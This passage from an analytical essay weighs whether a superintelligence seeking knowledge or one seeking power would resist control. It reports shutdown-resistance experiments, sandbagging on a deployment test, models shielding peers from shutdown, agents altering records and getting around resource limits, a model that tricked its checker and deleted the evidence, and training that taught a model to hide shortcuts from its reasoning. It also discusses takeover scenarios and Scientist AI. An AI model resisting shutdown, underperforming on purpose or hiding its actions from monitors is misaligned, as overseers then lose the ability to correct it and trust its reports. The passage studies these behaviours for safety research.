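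These results don't rule out a weak wish to survive. If Gemini resisted in 0.3% of runs on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000. The models may also have doubted that the threat was real. In a third of the runs where Gemini disobeyed in the original version, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. That share rose to 89% in the version that told it beforehand to allow a shutdown.

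Palisade's follow-up paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Clearer instructions usually reduced the resistance. But when Palisade told models that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the resistance of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. The two groups still largely agree about motive, since Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance mainly to a drive to complete tasks.

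A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that an AI that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is still reasoning exactly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. In the commenter's view, the AI's response to clearer instructions shows only that it currently cares more about obeying. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is different from acquiring a general habit of self-preservation through training. He thought the experiment gave evidence only for the first.

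The commenter is right about K, which would resist shutdown for the same reason as these models, and the researcher is right that the experiment gives no reason to suspect anything like P. But the clearest comparison comes from shutting a system down after its work is finished, and K's operators can never run that test if its goal is open-ended.

Gerson and Aditya describe a similar case in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*. They told the model DeepSeek R1 that it was taking a test to determine whether it could be deployed, and left it a document explaining that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed. R1 could have scored nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the testers wanted a low score, even though its behaviour looked like an attempt to get deployed. When the researchers rewrote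 the material to remove that impression, the share of runs with low scores fell to 6.5% with one wording and 4.2% with another, close to R1's ordinary error rate. The same changes also reduced low scores in o3, though the researchers later said they were less sure about that model because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

Unclear instructions don't explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown, although their instructions didn't stress finishing a task. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had a friendly history with. This looks more like the Hugging Face agents' willingness to help their peers than K or P. It could also be a response to the scenario, because a story about a friendly colleague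 in danger suggests that a character in it should help.

### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Investigators corrected their first impression of the Hugging Face attack largely by reading what the agents had written. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson recommend reading a model's reasoning as the first step, because it shows how the model understood its situation. They treat this reasoning as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by changing the situation.

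One of their experiments shows why. They asked Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, to improve an email to investors, and left it a legal file revealing that the company's main customer was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi raised the issue in 65% of runs and gave many reasons, including the law, the investors' interests and human rights. Removing the ethical content from the file cut the rate to 35%, a far larger effect than removing any other single reason. Yet ethics was not the reason Kimi mentioned most often.

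Even that finding was incomplete, because the rate changed when the researchers varied who would receive the email. It was 88% for the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. A model that cared only about the abuse should have told the regulator at least as often as the board. Kimi evidently also cared about who had money at stake, or associated such people with a duty to disclose.

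Some motives appeared only after the researchers removed stronger ones. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several other reasons had been removed. In the three-period race, a slight preference for control could likewise stay hidden until growth was fast enough.

Written reasoning is also easy to spoil. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning. The company had examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

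Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. Anybody who judged the model only by its words would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

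In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The model need not have decided to hide anything, because training could have favoured reasoning that left out the penalised words. Either way, an investigator can no longer tell from the reasoning what the model is doing.

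The Hugging Face agents put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. The investigators were unsure why, but one possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so its models never had a reason to hide it. If OpenAI had penalised bad thoughts in training, the investigators might have found no evidence against the theory that the agents wanted the answers.

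### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to particular ideas. This might reveal something missing from the model's written output.

80,000 Hours describes a case from Anthropic in which a model decided that a cryptographic puzzle was too hard, tricked the program that checked the answer, and arranged for the evidence to be deleted. As it deleted the files, features related to strategic manipulation became active, and a tool that puts activations into words described the action as a clean-up to avoid detection. From the deletion alone, one could have argued that the model was only tidying up after itself.

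The features help establish that the model was concealing something, but they don't show its final goal. K and P would both have active features for manipulation while misleading the council. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to find how the system represents its final goal, then show that changing this representation changes which offers the system accepts.

Some evidence suggests that training leaves traces researchers can find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. Their activations differ even at the start of random, unrelated text, and adding the difference back into the model makes it write text that resembles its new training material. If K's designers had kept a copy from before its last round of training, they could make the same comparison to see whether that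 training had introduced anything about power.

Researchers often test their tools on "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known problem. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* explains that people had long claimed to understand models from their internal workings, but couldn't show they had learned anything that wasn't available from the models' outputs. A planted problem provides a right answer to check against. But if narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, a planted problem may be easier to find than a goal that has grown gradually over months of varied training. Success on model organisms is therefore only modest evidence that the same tools would find P's wish for power.

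### From today's agents to a superintelligence

The incidents support the part of the galaxy argument that concerns K. Current agents have taken outside compute, deceived people and attacked a company without any sign that they valued power for its own sake. Premises 3 and 4 concern a far more capable system, but to finish a task, current agents have already taken things they were not supposed to have.

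We can infer less about a superintelligence from the lack of known attempts at long-term power. METR found that agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering. 80,000 Hours mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and in four attempts it made nothing. An agent this bad at business would probably be bad at taking over a utility, so it would have little reason to try even if it wanted the power. As with the takeover calculation for K, an agent that doesn't try when its chance of success is low might still try when the chance is high.

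Current tasks also end, usually within hours or days. The agents in these cases sought whatever would help them pass a test or finish a set of problems, and a few more credits or a look at the scorer was enough for that. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how much an equally determined agent would take if its task lasted for centuries.

The methods may carry over to a superintelligence less well than the findings. METR expects monitoring of written reasoning to work at present because the most advanced models depend on such reasoning for hard problems. Because of how they are designed, each company's best model can't do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A superintelligence with a different design might not need to write anything, and one that did might control what it wrote. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what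 appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not exist yet.

Changing the instructions works well on models that respond to the change without considering who made it and why. Gemini already raised the possibility that its shutdown was a trick, although it showed no sign of having a secret to protect. P would have a secret, and if it guessed the experiment's purpose, it could hide that secret by complying in all 1,000 runs.

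Engineers might therefore learn most about a system like K by examining its earlier versions, while they are still poor at strategy and have to reason in writing. They could run the shutdown and resource tests on each version and compare its activations with those of the previous version. A goal could still change in the final stage of training, when the system becomes capable enough to hide the change.

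## Whether the motive matters if the behaviour is the same

Suppose either K or P has taken over most of a region's electricity. The hospital has the same blackouts in both cases, and the council is equally unable to refuse. Residents might reasonably say that the motive makes no difference to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this view. "The issue is not malice, but indifference," they write of a superintelligence with strange goals and no wish to harm anyone. The problem arises if the best way to get what it wants doesn't involve happy, free people. Whatever its goals, it would want its plans to succeed reliably. It would rather finish in a week than in a century, because less can go wrong, and it would prefer plans in which nobody else makes an important decision. It would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might claim a share of the resources.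 All of this applies to K, whose astronomy is still at risk from a council that approves 95% of its applications.

On the other view, the motive matters because it predicts what the system will do next. That prediction is useful as long as people can still respond.

### What K and P would do next

Whether a system eventually stops acquiring electricity depends more on whether its goal has an end than on whether it seeks knowledge or power. A system that wants to answer a question it can settle would eventually stop, and so would one that wants control of a single power station. A system that always wants more knowledge would not stop, and neither would one that always wants more power.

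K would also accept a substitute for control. Suppose it controls enough electricity to run 100 units of simulation a year for 20 years, or 2,000 in total. A university offers it 150 units a year if it gives up that control. K would get 3,000 units if the university kept its word, but in any year the university might withdraw the offer for good. K should accept if the chance of this is below about 4% a year. At 10%, it could expect only about 1,200 units. P would refuse whatever the chance, because it would be giving up control for computing time that somebody else could switch off. People can therefore bargain with K, but only if K trusts them. If operators often broke their promises, K would have a reason to behave like P.

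A superintelligence that seeks knowledge (K) would sell an idle power station if the upkeep cost more than the station was ever likely to be worth to it, or trade spare chips for telescope time. One that seeks power (P) would keep both. But K has no reason to return something that costs nothing to keep. It might finish its astronomy and still keep others locked out of the power grid, because letting them back in would not teach it anything about galaxies.

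Changing the goal would affect K's behaviour more than P's. If engineers replaced K's goal with publishing a catalogue by March, K would lose its reason to lobby for power lines. Giving P an interest in catalogues would not help unless the engineers also removed its desire for power. But either system would resist the change if it could. K, for example, would expect to learn less about galaxies once it no longer cared about them. The engineers would therefore have to act while K was still unable to stop them.

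The AI safety researcher Max Harms wants to avoid this conflict by making obedience to correction an AI's only goal. Other approaches usually add obedience as a constraint on another goal, and that goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction. When Harms discussed the idea with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in October 2025, there had been essentially no experiments on it.

K's advantages over P all assume that K continues to want electricity only for the sake of knowledge.

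### How a means can become an end

Bales and colleagues describe an AI that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When the researchers put it in an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields. It may have come to value them, or it may only have had a habit of picking them up, but either way it was collecting something it no longer needed.

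Rewards can cause the same problem if they give credit for progress. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues discuss an agent whose learned rewards gave it credit for positions that usually led to success. It climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Their main theorem is that a very small confusion of this kind can be enough. Let r be what people actually want in each state, and V how good the future looks from that state. The agent's learned reward is a mixture,

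r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where β measures how far the reward confuses means with ends. In the earlier example with a stepping stone, a β of only 1.2% makes staying there appear to earn about 10.8 points per step, compared with 9.9 for going on to the goal, so the agent stays.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can rarely reach the real reward but can easily keep a promising position. K's work fits this, because discoveries are rare and a power station can run for decades. Even a small error in K's rewards could lead it to guard power stations instead of studying galaxies.

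Alex Turner argues on his blog, TurnTrout, that ordinary training could produce a desire for power in many kinds of agent. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own. Many tasks involve gaining some power, such as money or computing capacity, so training will repeatedly reinforce whatever in the system led it to gain that power. Turner thinks the AI will probably learn to seek power for its own sake, not only for the user's benefit. In the Alignment Forum version, he says only that there is a "decent chance" of this. He suspects that flattery in chatbots has a similar origin, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

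In a mild case, the AI would reserve slightly more compute than it needed, or move a little of the user's money into its own Bitcoin wallet. In a dangerous case, it would copy itself to another set of machines, on the grounds that the copy could keep serving the user if something happened to the original. It might sincerely believe this. Turner's argument doesn't require the AI to have a secret long-term plan, or even to dislike people.

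One objection is that it is prudent for an agent facing unpredictable tasks to keep spare compute. Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they will seek power in ways that don't seem to serve any larger plan. A prudent agent might fit both predictions. ROME's cryptocurrency mining fits the second, but it also fits trial and error by an agent with no interest in money. A more informative test would be whether an agent keeps collecting a resource that is plainly useless, as the shield collector did.

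The last step of Turner's argument is the least certain, because training that rewards taking compute could reinforce either motive. Turner himself argues that supervisors cannot select the right motive by rewarding good results or approved methods, so he would like to base rewards on the model's activations instead. That might work if researchers could tell the two motives apart in the activations, but it could also teach the model to hide the difference, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

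If Turner is right, a system that starts out as K could gradually acquire some of P's desire for power. Changing its goal from galaxies to something else would not remove that desire.

### Why a means may be safer than an end

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone who only cares about baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts. But while the baker is out buying cocoa powder, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a serious problem. The goal of buying cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, because pursuing it must not ruin the rest of the plan.

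K's search for electricity has limits of this kind. K wouldn't cut off the electricity to its own telescope or bankrupt the factory that makes its chips. P might do either if it gained enough power in return.

Their second example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and shares the kitchen with other chefs. Clean plates help with nearly every dish, so the chef has reason to leave them where everyone can find them rather than hoard them. The chef also has reason to be predictable and to tell the others where the eggs are.

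Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a final goal at all. If most people's plans depend on the same few things, an AI that left those things alone would rarely interfere with anyone's plans. They suggest building a mind whose goals are all instrumental, like buying cocoa, and propose training systems to work alongside many copies of themselves to see whether they become more cooperative.

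Commenters on the essay pointed out that the chefs all want the restaurant to succeed. K and the council share no such goal. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city, so the limits on K protect its telescopes but may not protect the town. One commenter predicted that an AI without a final goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Someone replied that the AI would build them only where they didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave them easy for others to use.

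This still leaves open whose plans count. Another commenter recalled a camping trip on which a friend played loud music at night. The others thought it was harmless because no people were nearby, but the commenter worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Similarly, a chef with good habits doesn't keep the kitchen comfortable for cockroaches. An AI would have to care about people to some extent before it would count a power line across their land as a drawback.

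An AI that counted everyone's plans might be unable to do anything, since almost any power line would interfere with somebody's. Unlike an AI that answers to a particular person, one with no final goal may have nobody to ask what to do. The idea also gives little guidance about policing or war, where one side plans to defeat the other's plans.

For K as described, the argument shows only that K will protect whatever its astronomy depends on, including people, for as long as it needs them. Even this protection would weaken if training made K seek electricity for its own sake, because K would then have a reason to gather electricity at the expense of its astronomy.

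### Stopping points and limits on resources

In *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2025) asks whether we should manage such goals as features rather than try to eliminate them as failures. The galaxy case suggests several ways to manage them, depending on which premise we want to make false.

Giving K a goal with a stopping point would remove premise 1. Its designers could ask it for the masses of the galaxies in one survey, to within 5% and with 99% confidence, and have it shut down afterwards. Many AI agents already do tasks that end within hours or days. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AIs that plan over an unlimited future, although he expects demand for some that work towards goals years away, such as helping a company grow. The shutdown experiments are mildly encouraging too, since Gemini always complied when the shutdown came after it had submitted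 its answers.

However, a stopping point does not restrict how K reaches its target. Suppose K has a 95% chance of reaching its target if it waits for the utility, and a 99% chance if it controls the utility. If K wants to make success as likely as possible, it will prefer control. The designers could tell K to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. K would then have no reason to prefer control, but also no reason to avoid it, so it would still need a preference for plans that disturb other people less.

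The designers might also fail to give K the goal they intended. Carlsmith mentions that an AI meant to be harmless could come to want to minimise harm even in the distant future. That goal would not end when its individual tasks did.

Limits on resources are aimed at premise 4. The operators could give K a fixed number of chips and a spending cap, and watch for any attempt to get more. Another power station might still be useful to K, but trying to get one wouldn't be worthwhile. Developers already use limits like these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around them. If K had an open-ended goal, it would treat each limit as an obstacle, and it would be better at removing obstacles than those agents were.

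The designers could instead build the limit into the goal by counting only what K learns on the machines people have assigned to it. Stolen compute would then be worthless to K, so premise 3 would be false for theft. But K would still have a reason to influence how many machines people assigned to it, and could try to do so at the council hearing.

### Scientist AI

Premise 1 would also be false if the system had no goal at all. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build an honest alternative to current AI (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, 2026). His design, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. He attributes such hidden goals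 to training that makes AI imitate people and then rewards it for pleasing them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. It is built around a predictor that takes a statement, such as "black holes stop large galaxies from making stars", and returns the probability that it is true. Like Orseau's agents, the predictor starts with a prior and approximates the result of updating it on the data with Bayes' rule. Orseau's agents then choose the action they expect to learn the most from. The predictor only returns probabilities, and its training gives it no incentive to acquire instruments, such as another telescope, to collect more data.

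To keep the predictor from picking up human goals, its designers would convert most of its training text into records of who said what. If an astronomer wrote that black holes heat the gas, the predictor would learn only that the astronomer wrote this, and would have to explain why. The explanation might be that the claim is true. If someone in the text begged not to die, the predictor would treat the plea as evidence about that person, not as something to imitate. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts from the start.

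Training would also use a fixed set of data, and would never reward the predictor for what its answers caused. If it forecast a chip shortage and buyers panicked, causing the shortage, it would not be rewarded in that round of training for being right. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. Separate software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each answer was to cause certain harms, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high.

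Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

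How much the theorem reassures us depends on these two numbers, which are hard to know for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster required 30 false reassurances, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 30 would be one in 10³⁰. But a single hidden goal could produce all 30, so the errors might not be independent. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated errors are rare whatever causes them, and that nothing in training favours them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how neural networks learn and needs experiments to support it.

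Most of those experiments were still to come in 2026. The July paper states what converting the training text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In an April interview with Wiblin, Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. LawZero would also adapt existing models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a version as large as the leading models would cost billions. The research LawZero listed in November included overviews of the design and an experiment on whether existing language models could detect disturbances to their own activations.

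The most serious objection is that users can build an agent around a predictor. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve the user's goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Suppose the user wants a much finer galaxy model by 2040. The predictor gives a 30% chance of success if the site waits for the utility, 45% if it writes better applications, and 80% if it also helps elect two friendly council members. The program chooses the election campaign. The predictor has no goals and reported its actual estimates, but the whole system behaves like K, and premise 1 is true again.

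Bengio himself wants to build agents from the predictor. He told Wiblin that one could ask the predictor for the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and he believes he can extend the guarantees to such agents. The safety check might then block the election campaign, but only if somebody had counted that kind of influence as a harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the published safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor.

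Someone could also remove the safety check, or tell the system to fend for itself. Bengio now thinks people are more likely to use AI to concentrate power than to lose control of AI by accident. He told Fortune in January 2026 that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

It is also unclear whether enough people would settle for a predictor. Bales and colleagues cite Carlsmith's argument that goals are very useful for complex tasks, so designers might add them deliberately, or they might emerge in training. They also note Eric Drexler's opposing argument that advanced AI without goals is possible and desirable. But Bengio himself said that companies were building agents because "That's where they can make the fast buck". Wiblin reports that critics also worry AI is advancing too fast for Scientist AI to arrive in time.

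Still, if the predictor had no goals of its own, a wrapped version would be easier to deal with than K. Engineers could read and change the goal in the code of the program around it, so nobody would have to infer the goal from the system's electricity use. A user who wanted power could write P's goal there just as easily, but an inspector who read the code would find it.
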